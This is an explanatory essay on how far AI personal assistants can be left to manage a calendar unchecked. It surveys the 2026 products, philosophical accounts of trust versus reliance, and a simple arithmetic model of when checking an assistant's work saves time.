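# Trust and Delegation: Whether AI Assistants Can Be Left to Manage Everyday Tasks Such as a Calendar

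## What handing over a calendar involves, and the argument about trust

An AI assistant is a system that can act in its user's accounts, for example by sending email or changing a calendar. It is built on a language model, a program that learns to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. The companies that sell these assistants mostly call them personal agents. A chatbot answers questions but leaves any action to the user. An assistant, as Shivam explains in *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark*, starts from a goal, plans the steps towards it and carries them out through the applications its user has connected. By late 2026 several large companies had put one on the market, and how much to leave to it had become a practical question for millions of people.

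Delegation means giving another party a task together with some authority to decide how to do it. Someone who dictates a reply word for word has delegated little more than the typing. The principal is the person the assistant acts for, usually its user. Supervision means checking the assistant's work while it is going on or before it takes effect, usually through an approval prompt, which asks the user to confirm an action before the assistant carries it out. Autonomy is the range of actions the assistant may take without asking first. It varies by action as well as by product, so the same assistant may be allowed to read every entry in a calendar but not delete any.

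### The parts of calendar management

Managing a calendar is routine work, but it depends on preferences that people seldom write down, and most of it affects other people. For example, a user named Helen has nothing on her calendar for Thursday afternoon. On Tuesday, a client asks to meet her that Thursday from 2:30 to 3:30, and a colleague asks for 3:00 to 3:30. Helen also collects her son from school on Thursdays, leaving at 3:15 and returning at about four. She has never put the pickup in her calendar because she has never needed reminding.

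An assistant that sees only the calendar and the inbox will find only one of the three conflicts. The obvious fix is to accept the client's invitation and offer the colleague 3:30, but then the end of the client meeting and all of the colleague's would overlap with the school run. It is harder to say what Helen would have done. She might have asked the client to start at two, or seen the colleague first if the colleague wanted to discuss what to tell the client.

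The case is close to what the makers of AI assistants advertise. In Google's November 2026 post *Put Gemini to work for you*, a parent describes forwarding a batch of school emails to the company's assistant, Gemini. In under a minute, Gemini had added every date to the family calendar, invited the parent's wife, spotted a clash with basketball practice, and offered to text another parent about swapping carpool duty. But Gemini could find the school dates in the emails, whereas Helen's pickup isn't recorded anywhere an assistant could look.

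How much a mistake matters depends on how easily someone can undo it. An action is reversible if someone can undo it without much trouble for anyone it affects, which is a demanding standard because it covers everyone involved. Helen can undo nearly any change to her own calendar with a click or two, so almost everything looks reversible to her, but it may not look that way to other people.

Reading the calendar has the fewest consequences, because it changes nothing and nobody else notices it. But nobody can undo it, since the system may keep or pass on what it has read, and a calendar holds other people's details as well as the user's. When Meta brought its assistant Muse to the UK, it acknowledged that a connected calendar invite might include the name or details of someone who does not use the product. The company says it does not link such information to any Meta account.

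If the assistant suggests 3:30 only to Helen, she can ignore it without affecting anyone else. Suggesting it to the colleague reveals something about Helen's afternoon, and the colleague may keep the half hour free. Withdrawing the offer takes a one-line apology before the colleague answers, but rather more once the colleague has accepted and moved something else to make room.

Accepting or declining an invitation affects the organiser and often everyone else invited. Helen can change a yes to a no at any point before the meeting, but she cannot as easily undo what the client did because of the yes, such as booking a room or asking a second person to keep an hour free. A mistaken no can be worse. The slot may go to someone else that afternoon, and a client may take an unexplained refusal as a sign that the account matters little to Helen.

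Moving a meeting causes the same trouble for everyone who attends. Helen can drag the entry back in a second, but six people who have rearranged their day around the new time cannot undo their changes as quickly. If somebody else called the meeting, she can only ask them to move it.

Negotiating with other people is the hardest part to take back, because the assistant says things on the principal's behalf. While settling a time with the client's office over four emails, it may explain why Thursday is awkward, or let slip that Helen would move her colleague to suit the client. Helen can cancel the appointment, but the client still knows what she was willing to give up. AI companies are moving towards assistants that handle these negotiations. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026) says that each of its assistants, called dots, will soon have an email address, so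 that a user can copy it into a scheduling thread and have it find a time that suits everyone. Google's assistant already telephones businesses in the United States. In the post about school emails, it also rang two car dealerships at once, disclosing that it was an AI, then made an appointment with one of them and entered it in the calendar.

These actions get harder to undo in roughly that order, from reading to negotiating. But the harm a mistake does also depends heavily on who else is involved, which the type of action does not reveal. Mistakenly accepting a place at a webinar for two hundred people does no harm, while declining one meeting with the wrong person may do a good deal.

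### The assistants on sale in late 2026

Software companies have wanted to build a personal assistant for decades. The Week's *Muse* traces the attempts from Microsoft's Clippy in the 1990s, through Apple's Siri (2011) and Amazon's Alexa (2014), to OpenClaw, Austrian developer Peter Steinberger's 2025 program, which has free access to its user's computer and apps. The largest firms followed with products for the general public in 2026.

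Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September and in the UK in November. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can send email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Muse is free within limits, with subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month for heavier use, according to The Business Times' *Meta’s new Muse AI app tops charts, draws strong reviews*. OpenAI announced dots on 29 September. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told developers they could delegate to one as they would to an engineer or a chief of staff, CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reported. At first dots came only with more expensive plans. According to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*, OpenAI began extending them on 2 December to the $20-a-month Plus plan and to the European Economic Area, the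 UK and Switzerland.

Google presented its own agent in May as Gemini Spark and renamed it Tasks in November. The company made it free in six countries on 17 November and announced an extension to 190 countries and territories on 2 December, excluding the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria, according to Infobae's *Google habilitó gratis en 190 países la función de Gemini* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Duet, previewed on 21 October, is designed for a narrower audience of professionals and small businesses, and opened with a waitlist for American subscribers to two paid plans. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* also lists Grok Bot from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, Microsoft's Autopilot and a startup called Instinct, and Apple has rebuilt Siri along similar lines.

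All of these products work better the more data they can access. Muse requests access to the user's email account and calendar and then, to work at full capacity, to the address book, bank account and credit card, The Week reports. Dots can connect to email and calendars from Google, Microsoft or Apple's iCloud. Claude Duet needs a connection to apps such as email and calendar to have any context for its work, according to CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know*. Google's Tasks can draw on Gmail, Calendar, Drive and Maps, along with dozens of outside apps, though Google leaves those connections off until the user turns them on. Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, thinks Google has an advantage because people need not decide whether to trust it with data it probably already holds.

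The makers also say when their assistants ask for permission. Muse checks with its user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, though the user can loosen the settings for some tasks. Anthropic built Claude Duet to ask before it sends a message, pays for something, signs a document or deletes anything, according to the announcement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026). OpenAI's dots may read but not change anything when they work on their own initiative. Google lets users set routine steps to "Always allow" so that the assistant does not keep asking, and OpenAI considers it an improvement that its dots now ask less often for permission that users have already given.

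These rules don't clearly cover changes to a calendar. The makers' examples of actions that require a confirmation prompt are mostly messages and purchases. Declining an invitation may count as a message, since it usually sends the organiser a notice, or as housekeeping. Google's account of the school emails mentions no confirmation before the invitations went to the narrator's wife. Shivam observes that deciding which actions require approval remains a challenge.

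There is less data on how many people use these assistants than on how many could. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Muse had been downloaded 10.9 million times by 20 October, including 10.2 million times in the United States, and that 2.5 million people used it on 16 October. Exame's *Muse, IA da Meta, supera 10 milhões de downloads nos EUA* (2026) gives both numbers and warns against confusing them. The daily count can miss people who use Muse only once a week. The only figure for dots is an upper limit, OpenAI's total of more than 100 million paying subscribers, which iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers* reports. Google's figure of "hundreds of millions" of eligible users also counts people who could use Tasks. None of these figures measures how many people let an assistant accept or move a meeting.

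Many people say they are wary of sharing passwords with AI agents. Around the time of the launch of Meta's Muse, the investment bank Oppenheimer asked 1,500 American consumers about doing so. According to International Business Times Australia's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Tops 3.4 Million Downloads and Hits No. 1*, 58% would share passwords with no AI agent, while 30% said they would trust Google with them, 23% Apple, 16% ChatGPT and 8% Meta. Sharing passwords takes more trust than sharing a calendar, and what people tell pollsters only loosely predicts what they install. Muse was the most popular free iPhone app in the United States ten days after its release.

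### The argument

The makers themselves connect usefulness with trust. OpenAI writes that for an assistant to be truly helpful its user must feel comfortable trusting it, Meta calls handing over tasks "an act of trust", and Anthropic describes Claude Duet as "a partner you can trust". Behind such remarks lies an argument with five steps:

1. An assistant is useful only if it saves more time and attention than it takes.
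2. For small recurring tasks, checking every step uses up most of the saving.
3. So a useful assistant must mostly act unchecked.
4. Leaving it unchecked is reasonable only if trust in it is warranted.
5. So useful delegation depends on warranted trust.

Step 1 weighs the benefit of delegating against everything delegating requires, including the time spent explaining a task and correcting mistakes. Siegler reckons that saving even five minutes on each task adds up quickly. Punto Informatico's *Gemini Tasks, cos'è e come funziona l'assistente AI gratuito di Google* ends with the opposite worry, that delegating can itself become a job.

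Step 2 applies only to small recurring tasks. Suppose the assistant asks Helen whether to accept the client at 2:30 and offer the colleague 3:30. To answer well, she has to picture Thursday, remember the pickup and weigh the client against the colleague, just as she would without an assistant. The prompt saves her only from writing two short replies. Step 2 doesn't cover tasks that take hours to do and a minute to check, such as comparing a year of electricity bills. The word "mostly" in step 3 also leaves room for a check on the occasional action with large consequences.

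Step 4 introduces a standard of reasonableness. People can still leave an assistant unchecked because they are busy or because nothing has gone wrong so far. Reliance means acting on the expectation that something will work, and trust is, at minimum, reliance without checking. Philosophers disagree about what more trust requires. Trust is warranted when good evidence supports the belief that the trusted party will do the task acceptably. OpenAI's phrase about feeling comfortable describes a state of mind, which a user could reach without such evidence. Step 5 states only a dependence and does not establish whether trust in any assistant now on sale is warranted, for a calendar or for anything else.

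A sceptic can accept all five steps and add three:

6. AI assistants now need constant checking.
7. What needs constant checking cannot show that it deserves to go unchecked.
8. So everyday tasks can never be handed to them.

Step 6 is a factual claim about current products, and whether it is true may depend on the task, such as reading a calendar or negotiating with a client. The makers concede part of it. Google says it has not eliminated all mistakes, and Anthropic admits that Claude Duet can misjudge how urgent something is, according to NDTV Profit's *What Is Claude Duet?*.

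Step 7 is a claim about evidence. If Helen reviews every proposed change and corrects the bad ones, then after six months her calendar is in good order, but she and the assistant have produced that order together, so it doesn't directly show what the assistant would have done with the same invitations alone. To find that out she would have to stop checking, and by step 4 she may not reasonably do so until she has the evidence. Step 6 covers only the present. This circle, in which the need for checking blocks the evidence that would end that need, is supposed to take the sceptic from there to the "never" in step 8.

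## What trust adds to reliance, and whether software can be trusted

According to step 4, leaving an assistant unchecked is reasonable only if trust in it is warranted. Several philosophers hold that nobody can trust software, because only people can deserve trust. If they are right, and step 4 is true as it stands, then it would never be reasonable to let an assistant manage a calendar unchecked, however well it did the job, and the sceptic could reach that conclusion without examining any product. We should therefore ask what trust is and what it adds to reliance before asking whether any assistant has earned it.

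In 1986, Annette Baier proposed that the possibility of betrayal shows that someone has trusted and not merely relied, and philosophers have since used questions about betrayal to distinguish the two. For example, a client expects Helen on Friday at ten, waits twenty minutes, and leaves when she doesn't come. Helen might have written the appointment in a paper diary but missed it because two pages stuck together. Her secretary, Martin, might have agreed the time with the client by telephone and forgotten to enter it. Or an AI assistant might have agreed the time by email and failed to enter it. The client loses the same twenty minutes in each case. The diary at most malfunctioned, but Baier's proposal raises the question of whether Martin betrayed Helen, and whether the assistant did.

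### Delegation without supervision

The working definition of trust so far, reliance without checking, is close to Taddeo's account in *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly*. In her view, trust is a property of a relation that two parties already have, such as buying, negotiating, communicating or delegating, rather than a relation itself, and it changes how that relation goes. For example, Alice tells Bob that the grocery store down the road is closed for the day, and Bob, who trusts her, starts thinking about where else to shop. The relation here is communication, and trust means it takes Bob less effort, because he doesn't walk down the road to look or ask Alice how she knows. Taddeo calls trust a second-order property because it belongs to the communication and not to Alice or Bob.

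In her full definition, a trustor has a goal and chooses to achieve it through a task that another agent, the trustee, performs. If the trustor also considers the trustee trustworthy, the relation becomes advantageous to the trustor, and that advantage is trust. The trustor shows this trust by delegating without supervision. The agents can be human or artificial, so the definition applies in the same way to Martin and the AI assistant. Helen trusts either of them if she thinks them trustworthy, hands over her appointments and doesn't look at the results. The definition doesn't apply to the paper diary, because it performs no task and Helen delegates nothing to it.

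Taddeo cares about trust for the reason behind step 3, applied to society as a whole. Without trust in doctors, teachers or drivers, everyone would spend much of their time checking other people's work instead of doing their own. But people can delegate without supervision, the outward mark of trust, even when they don't trust. If the assistant sends Helen so many notices that she stops reading them, she is no longer supervising it. This neglect saves her as much attention as trust would, but she may have no view on whether the assistant is trustworthy, or may suspect that it isn't.

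Taddeo warns against what she calls "trust and forget", in which people stop noticing a technology until something goes badly wrong. Her example is COMPAS, software used in the American justice system to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had wrongly rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Taddeo thinks pop-up messages reminding people that an algorithm is at work would help a little, but each one fixes only one problem in one product. She puts more weight on rules about transparency, human oversight and liability.

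### Trust as not asking

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen treats something close to this forgetting as a form of trust in its own right. To trust a thing to do a job, he argues, is to have stopped asking whether it will. This attitude combines a disposition to accept straight away that the thing will do its job with a further disposition to dismiss questions about that acceptance. Strong evidence can still raise doubts, but it has to be stronger than would ordinarily be needed. A beginner and an experienced climber halfway up a wall both rely completely on the rope, but the beginner keeps worrying about it, while the experienced climber has stopped thinking about it and can attend to the climb.

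Nguyen gives the example of his phone calendar. He treats its alerts as instructions about where to go, and when there are none he assumes he has nowhere to be. Helen's missed appointment shows the risk in that assumption. If the assistant had entered the client's appointment for ten at night, she would probably have stopped to check. With the entry missing, the morning looked free and she had no reason to check. A gap in the calendar doesn't always mean free time, either, since Helen trusts her memory for the Thursday pickup instead of entering it.

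Nguyen's calendar contains only what he has put into it. The shopping list he shares with his spouse in a Google document is a closer match for an assistant. In the shop he buys whatever is on it without wondering who added what. He says that trusting the list gives his spouse the power to put things directly into his practical reasoning, and that it would let Google add or delete items too. The same is true of a calendar that an assistant can write to. If Helen simply follows her calendar, she already trusts the assistant's entries, even if she would tell a pollster that she doesn't trust AI. She can withhold that trust only by telling the assistant's entries apart from her own and going back to checking them.

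This kind of trust assumes nothing about minds, so people can have it in a rope, a phone or the ground. Nguyen thinks all of these can betray us in something like the way a failing memory does. We react sharply because something we had made part of how we function has stopped working as a part, not because the rope has done wrong. A collapsing bookshelf is only annoying, but a phone that starts scrolling at random provokes a stronger reaction. If the administrative assistants in his university's payroll department failed him, Nguyen might be furious, but he wouldn't feel betrayed, because betrayal requires a closer connection, even between people. On this account, the paper diary could betray Helen if she has lived by it for twenty years, but an assistant she installed on Tuesday probably could not. Whether Martin could betray her would depend on how closely they work together.

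Nguyen admits that philosophers who work on trust tend to find talk of being betrayed by the ground bizarre. He is also much more confident that the unquestioning attitude exists than he is in his detailed account of it.

### Goodwill, interests and commitments

Most philosophers require more of the trusted party. Nguyen retells Baier's example of a teacher with a class at noon who uses a passer-by's daily walk past the door at five to twelve as the signal to leave. If the passer-by fails to appear one day, the teacher may be late but has no grounds for complaint unless the passer-by had promised to knock. Baier held that trusting people means attributing goodwill to them, and that the sense of betrayal comes from discovering that they have none. Objects can't have goodwill, so we can only rely on them.

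By this standard Martin's lapse was probably not a betrayal. If he is mortified, his goodwill is intact and he has only been careless. It would have been a betrayal if he had kept quiet about the appointment to embarrass Helen in front of the client. Onora O'Neill objected to Baier that a patient may trust a doctor for being professional, without expecting goodwill. The same seems true of secretaries, since Helen may not care whether Martin likes her as long as he records her appointments.

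Russell Hardin instead explained trust by the trusted person's interests. On his account, I trust you when I think it is in your interest to take mine seriously, typically because you want the relationship to continue. Martin wants to keep his job, and perhaps Helen's good opinion, so he has a reason to get her Fridays right. An AI assistant has no job to lose, but the company that sells it may want Helen to keep using it. On Hardin's account, then, the candidate for Helen's trust is the company rather than the software, and the company's interests only partly overlap with hers.

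Katherine Hawley's account suits the example best. In her view, we trust people when we believe they have a commitment and rely on them to meet it, and we distrust them when we believe they have a commitment but choose not to rely on them. Neither attitude makes sense without a commitment. Martin took on Helen's diary when he took the job, so he failed to meet an obligation to her when he forgot the client, whatever his feelings or career plans. The assistant may well have produced the sentence "I'll put that in your calendar", which would have been a commitment from Martin, but it is unclear who has made one here. If anyone has, it is the company, which has at most promised a product that generally does such tasks.

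Betrayal is a strong word for a missed appointment. In *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023), Viehoff imagines being slightly annoyed when a student he trusted to attend an online office hour doesn't show up. Whether we can demand an apology may be a better test for everyday tasks. Durán and Pozzi argue in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (2025) that when someone breaks our trust, we can rightly demand an explanation or an apology, which nobody can sensibly demand from a lamp. Martin, not the diary, owes Helen an apology for Friday. The assistant may well generate a fluent apology as soon as she complains, but that doesn't mean anyone has accepted the fault.

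### The sceptics' case

*Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) sets out the argument against trusting AI in its simplest form: something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, has goodwill or keeps to its moral obligations, and AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations, so they cannot be trustworthy. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI ethics, called the group's guiding idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Sceptics of this kind think it is a category mistake to call an AI system either one.

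In 2020, Mark Ryan considered whether software could meet a less demanding definition of trust, in an argument that Durán and Pozzi review. Software can't be trusted if trust requires the trusted party to act from goodwill or answer to moral expectations. It can be trusted if trust is only a calculation that the other party will probably perform, but then trust is no more than reliance, and feeling betrayed is no different from being disappointed. Ryan concluded that people should replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" or drop the phrase altogether.

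Joanna Bryson argued in 2018 that trust is a relation between peers. She also worried that malicious developers would escape liability by blaming their software's supposed autonomy or consciousness. Another sceptic, Al, fears that talk of trustworthy AI gives the impression that companies share responsibility with their systems or bear none. In *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, Stamatiou and Karakonstantis apply the sceptical view to voice assistants and answer the title's question with "It's complicated, but no".

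### Replies to the sceptics

Ryan's dilemma holds only if trust must be either a matter of motives and obligations or a calculation of likely performance. Nguyen's unquestioning attitude is a third option, which does not require the trusted thing to have a mind but still differs from reliance, as the beginner on the rope shows. *Caveat usor* (2023) avoids the dilemma in this way. It accepts the sceptics' point that some forms of trust need motives or a moral standing that current AI lacks, but it treats trust as a cluster of attitudes and holds that people can have the unquestioning kind towards AI.

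As Zanotti and colleagues describe it, Ferrario and colleagues have proposed a plainer version for doctors who use medical AI. At first the doctor relies on the system while revising her beliefs about how good it is. She begins to trust it when she stops revising those beliefs and simply relies on it. They call this simple trust, or reflective trust if she also believes her trust is justified. Step 4 requires more than that belief, since she could hold it without good evidence.

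The same people can count as trusting on one account and not on another. In a story philosophers of trust have often used, the citizens of Königsberg relied on the regularity of Immanuel Kant's daily walk. On Baier's account they didn't trust him, but on Nguyen's they did once they had stopped wondering whether he would come. Viehoff notes that Gordon has described the reverse case, in which someone seems to trust a person while monitoring them. Helen might go through the week with Martin every Monday and still trust him as much as any employer trusts a secretary. Viehoff doesn't clearly favor any account and treats the choice partly as a decision about which concept would serve people better. For the argument about calendars, the more useful concept is the one that depends on whether Helen checks, because checking takes her attention whatever she feels about Martin.

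Zanotti and colleagues prefer to treat trust between people and trust in AI as two notions with a common core, so that Baier's account of trust between people can stand without ruling out trust in AI. They don't think good performance is enough to make an AI system trustworthy, because then "trustworthy" would mean only "reliable". They propose that the difference lies in the ethically relevant choices that go into a system's design and use. For a scheduling assistant, one such choice might be whether it always moves the more junior person's meeting.

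Nickel's account fits delegation especially well. Nickel holds that trusting something means giving it discretion over a matter of value and expecting it to serve its purpose. The expectation applies to the system, while the blame for failure goes to its designers. Viehoff objects that if Helen's sense of betrayal is properly directed at the engineers, then her trust was too. Nguyen's example of climbers suggests an answer. A climber wondering about an old rope wants to know whether it will still hold after the wear it has had, and the manufacturer's good intentions don't settle that.

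Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, argues that people are now so vulnerable to the failures of AI systems that "mere reliance" no longer describes their position. Chen concedes that vulnerability alone doesn't separate trust from reliance, because people are vulnerable to tornadoes and don't resent them. He adds that AI systems have a purpose, which they get from the people who design and use them. That purpose distinguishes an assistant from the weather, but it also leads back to those people, and Bryson wanted responsibility to stay with them.

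In response to the fear that talk of trust lets companies escape responsibility, Viehoff cites research by Malle and Ullman, who found that people willing to rate an AI's trustworthiness were no more likely to hold it fully morally responsible. He also sees a drawback in giving up the word. If nobody can trust software, nobody can distrust it either, so a user who dislikes what an assistant does with her email can only decline to rely on it. He argues that people who are more or less forced to use a technology need to be able to say more than that they won't rely on it. He accepts that this is partly a guess about how people will use the words.

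### Who answers for the missed appointment

If the sceptics are right after all, step 4 must become the claim that leaving an assistant unchecked is reasonable only if unchecked reliance on it is warranted. "Reliance" alone would be too weak, because a person can rely on something while constantly checking it, as the beginner does with the rope. Helen would still need evidence that the assistant will handle her appointments acceptably. Step 5 changes in the same way. So the claim that nobody can trust software gives no support to step 8, the claim that nobody can ever leave everyday tasks to it.

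The sceptics' view matters more for blame. Martin can explain himself to Helen, apologise to the client and take more care next time because he minds having failed. If the assistant can't owe anyone anything, the blame has to go to its maker or to Helen. The maker is to blame if the assistant had the access it needed and failed to create the entry, and Helen is to blame if she had switched off its permission to edit her calendar and forgotten. Either way, Helen will have to apologise to the client, because the agreement was with her even if the assistant wrote the email.

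Philosophers who think Helen can trust the assistant mostly agree that she shouldn't blame the assistant itself. Nguyen doesn't hold that objects deserve moral criticism, and Nickel blames the designers. These philosophers and their opponents disagree about whether to call Helen's attitude before Friday trust, but much less about whom she can complain to afterwards.

Responsibility is harder to assign for Thursday's school run than for Friday's client. If the assistant books a meeting over the school run, its maker can fairly reply that no record of the pickup existed. But Helen never forgets the pickup, so she had no reason to write it down until she delegated her calendar. Durán and Pozzi report the worry that trust in AI opens a "responsibility gap", because developers can shift their responsibility onto the system. In Helen's case, a gap opens even though everyone has behaved reasonably.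 Taddeo calls for policies that settle the liabilities of designers, providers and users. With such policies, Helen would at least know in advance which mistakes are hers to prevent.

### Trusting, being trustworthy and having evidence

Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing she trusts. Durán and Pozzi illustrate the difference with Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years without any medical qualification before a court found her guilty of fraud. Her patients very likely trusted her even though she was not trustworthy. Someone can also be trustworthy without being trusted, as when prejudice about a person's gender or race leads others to doubt her.

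Evidence of trustworthiness is different from trust. Alemi's patients lacked the one fact that would have changed their minds. Nguyen's beginning climber has good evidence, having read that modern ropes don't break in ordinary climbing, but she still worries. He describes training by jumping off the wall repeatedly until falling becomes boring. The falls add little to her evidence, but they change her attitude. A few uneventful weeks can make the user of an AI assistant bored in the same way, even if she never had good evidence that it was trustworthy. Nguyen describes a new form of gullibility, in which people build each new technology into their lives before considering what it exposes them to.

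On some accounts, software can be trustworthy without having motives. According to Kara's summary, Simion and Kelp consider an AI system trustworthy if it reliably fulfils its intended function within ethically acceptable boundaries. Helen has to find out whether her assistant meets that standard.

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) argue in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that a user's trust is justified only with evidence of competence and of alignment. For a calendar, competence includes working out what Helen would choose. Alignment is a fit between the interests, values or incentives of the assistant, its developer and its user. Without it, a perfectly competent assistant might fill Helen's week to suit somebody else. Hardin's question about interests arises here too, and applies to the company as well as to the software. Manzini and most of her co-authors work at Google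 DeepMind, part of a company that sells such an assistant, so their demand for evidence applies to their own employer.

Manzini and colleagues want evidence from the assistant's design, the practices of the organisation behind it and governance by third parties. Helen can see little of this from her calendar. According to an entry in the online risk catalogue PromptRiskDB, developers know more than users about how an assistant works, what it optimises for and which safety checks it has been through, so users may struggle to tell when trust in a developer is justified. Someone else would have to gather and publish most of the evidence.

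Someone can consider such evidence and still trust, even on Nguyen's account. He imagines Esi, a researcher who studies the failures of human memory and doubts her own too, but still acts without hesitation on her memory of when her doctor's appointment is. Helen could likewise read an independent test of her assistant, or look over last month's bookings, and still rely on next Tuesday's without checking them.

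Step 6 is ambiguous once evidence is separated from trustworthiness. "AI assistants now need constant checking" may mean that they would make unacceptable mistakes if people left them alone. In that case they aren't yet trustworthy, and step 8 doesn't follow, because a later version might be. Or it may mean that nobody has good enough evidence that they would do well. An assistant could then already be fit to run Helen's calendar even though she has no good reason to let it. She would have no way to get such a reason only if the evidence had to come from her own checking. Manzini and colleagues name other sources, though Helen can't learn from a report on a company's practices how its assistant would handle a client who asks for half past two on a Thursday.

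## What supervision costs, and when an assistant should act or ask

Steps 1 to 3 lead to the claim that a useful assistant must mostly act unchecked. These steps are claims about amounts of time, so we can use arithmetic to test where they hold without knowing how good any particular assistant is. Helen's numbers below are illustrative, and readers who find them implausible can substitute their own.

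### The cost of one invitation

Suppose Helen has the assistant answer her meeting invitations. Answering one herself would take t minutes. Delegating it takes her i minutes of instruction, plus c minutes if she checks the answer before it goes out. The assistant gets a share e of its answers wrong. Helen's check misses a share m of those errors, and each error she catches takes f minutes to fix. An error that nobody catches uses up L minutes in apologies, rescheduling and other people's lost time.

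If Helen doesn't check, delegating an invitation saves this many minutes on average:

t − i − eL

If she does check, it saves:

t − i − c − e[(1 − m)f + mL]

The expression in square brackets is the average cost of an error when Helen checks, since she catches most errors at a cost of f each and misses the rest at a cost of L each. Comparing the two lines shows that checking is worthwhile when e(1 − m)(L − f) is greater than c. Her check catches an error in a share e(1 − m) of cases, and each catch saves L − f.

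Suppose Helen takes four minutes to answer an invitation herself. Instructing the assistant takes her half a minute, checking its work takes two minutes, and fixing an error she catches takes three. An uncaught error wastes 40 minutes, and she misses one error in five when she checks.

| Share of answers the assistant gets wrong | Minutes saved without checking | Minutes saved with checking |
|---|---|---|
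| 0% | 3.50 | 1.50 |
| 2% | 2.70 | 1.29 |
| about 6.8% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10% | −0.50 | 0.46 |
| 15% | −2.50 | −0.06 |

Helen does best to let the assistant answer her invitations unchecked if its error rate is below about 6.8%. Between there and about 14.4% she should check its answers, and above that she should answer the invitations herself. The best policy changes abruptly at these points, so if an update cut the error rate from 8% to 6%, she should go from checking everything to checking nothing. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds similar jumps in a more general model, where a small change in the ability of the worker or the AI can switch the best choice between doing the task oneself, delegating with checks and delegating without them.

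Step 2 does fairly well here. At a 2% error rate, checking cuts the saving by more than half, from 2.7 minutes to 1.29. At 10%, delegation is worthwhile only with checking, and it then saves Helen just 28 seconds an invitation, or less than five minutes on a day with ten of them.

Checking also limits what she can gain from a better assistant. If she checks every answer, even a flawless assistant saves her only 1.5 minutes, the same as she would save by not checking one that gets 5% of its answers wrong. On these numbers, a large saving does require leaving the assistant alone, as in step 3, but it also requires a low error rate, and leaving a bad assistant alone is worse than having none.

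### Whose minutes, and how many

Whether checking saves time depends heavily on L. Suppose the assistant wrongly accepts a webinar and the mistake would waste five minutes. A check takes two minutes and saves at most two, the difference between the loss and the time needed to fix it. Because the check also sometimes misses the error, it isn't worthwhile at any error rate. If the invitation comes from a client whose loss would mean 400 minutes of repair work for Helen, checking is worthwhile at any error rate above about 0.6%. With a single policy for the whole calendar, Helen will therefore check too much in some places and too little in others.

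It also matters whose time L includes. Suppose 10 of the 40 minutes are Helen's and 30 are her colleague's and the client's. If she counts only her own time, an assistant with a 10% error rate saves her 2.5 minutes per invitation when she doesn't check its work and 1.06 when she does, so she will stop checking. If she counts everyone's time, the unchecked assistant loses half a minute per invitation. Step 1 doesn't specify whose time and attention the assistant must save.

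*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an independent researcher's study of how to measure the time AI saves, uses two measures. A stopwatch records how long the user spent. A ledger also counts the errors that got through and the time lost to them later, often by someone else. Lijo compares these errors with the ones the person would have made alone, which is fairer to the assistant. If Helen botches one invitation in a hundred, doing the job herself takes an average of 4.4 minutes rather than four, and delegation looks 0.4 minutes better whether or not she checks the assistant's work.

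Helen is unlikely to know L with any precision. Lijo therefore works out how much time an average error would have to waste before the assistant stopped saving her time overall. Leaving aside Helen's own mistakes, an unchecked assistant saves her 3.5 minutes an invitation before errors. At an error rate of 2%, it saves her time overall as long as the average uncaught error wastes less than 175 minutes. She may well be able to say whether her typical scheduling mistake wastes three hours, even if she couldn't choose between 30 minutes and 50.

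### How long to check

So far Helen has either checked for two minutes or not at all, but she could also glance at an answer for twenty seconds. Lijo treats checking as a search in which each minute turns up less than the one before, and asks how long a sensible person would keep checking.

If a two-minute check finds four errors in five, as Helen's does, then by Lijo's formula, some checking is worthwhile once the error rate exceeds about 3.4%, half the threshold for a full two-minute check. Helen should check for about 30 seconds at an error rate of 5%, and for about 80 seconds at 10%.

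Under the formula, if an assistant errs 10% of the time, 80 seconds of checking still lets through wrong answers to about 3.4% of invitations. If it errs 5% of the time, 30 seconds of checking lets through the same share. The better assistant saves Helen time, but the client sees no fewer mistakes until the assistant is good enough for her to stop checking. The exact result depends on the assumed shape of the search, and the number of missed errors varies in Lijo's own tests with other shapes. Still, the result gives a reason to doubt that people who receive a principal's messages will benefit from better assistants as soon as the principal does.

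All this assumes that Helen knows the assistant's error rate. Someone who thinks an assistant is ten times more reliable than it is will check too little. In Lijo's example, where finding an error takes five minutes on average, they finish each task about 12 minutes sooner but lose 33.5 minutes once the extra errors are counted. Someone who thinks the assistant is ten times worse than it is loses only about seven minutes. Being too suspicious therefore loses less time than being too trusting, at least when errors are common enough to be worth looking for.

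Lijo tested part of this by having an AI reviewer, instead of a person, check AI-written briefs containing figures from company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment did not test people, so it gives no direct evidence of how well they check.

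### Long tasks and batches

Step 2 must be limited to small recurring tasks because an assistant can save time on larger ones even when someone checks its work. Lijo imagines an analyst who needs 90 minutes to write a one-page brief. With an AI draft, the analyst compares it with the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. Checking takes up much of that time, but the analyst still saves 56 minutes. Managing a calendar includes a few jobs like this. Finding an hour that suits eight people might take Helen 40 minutes of emailing, but she can see in a minute whether all eight have accepted.

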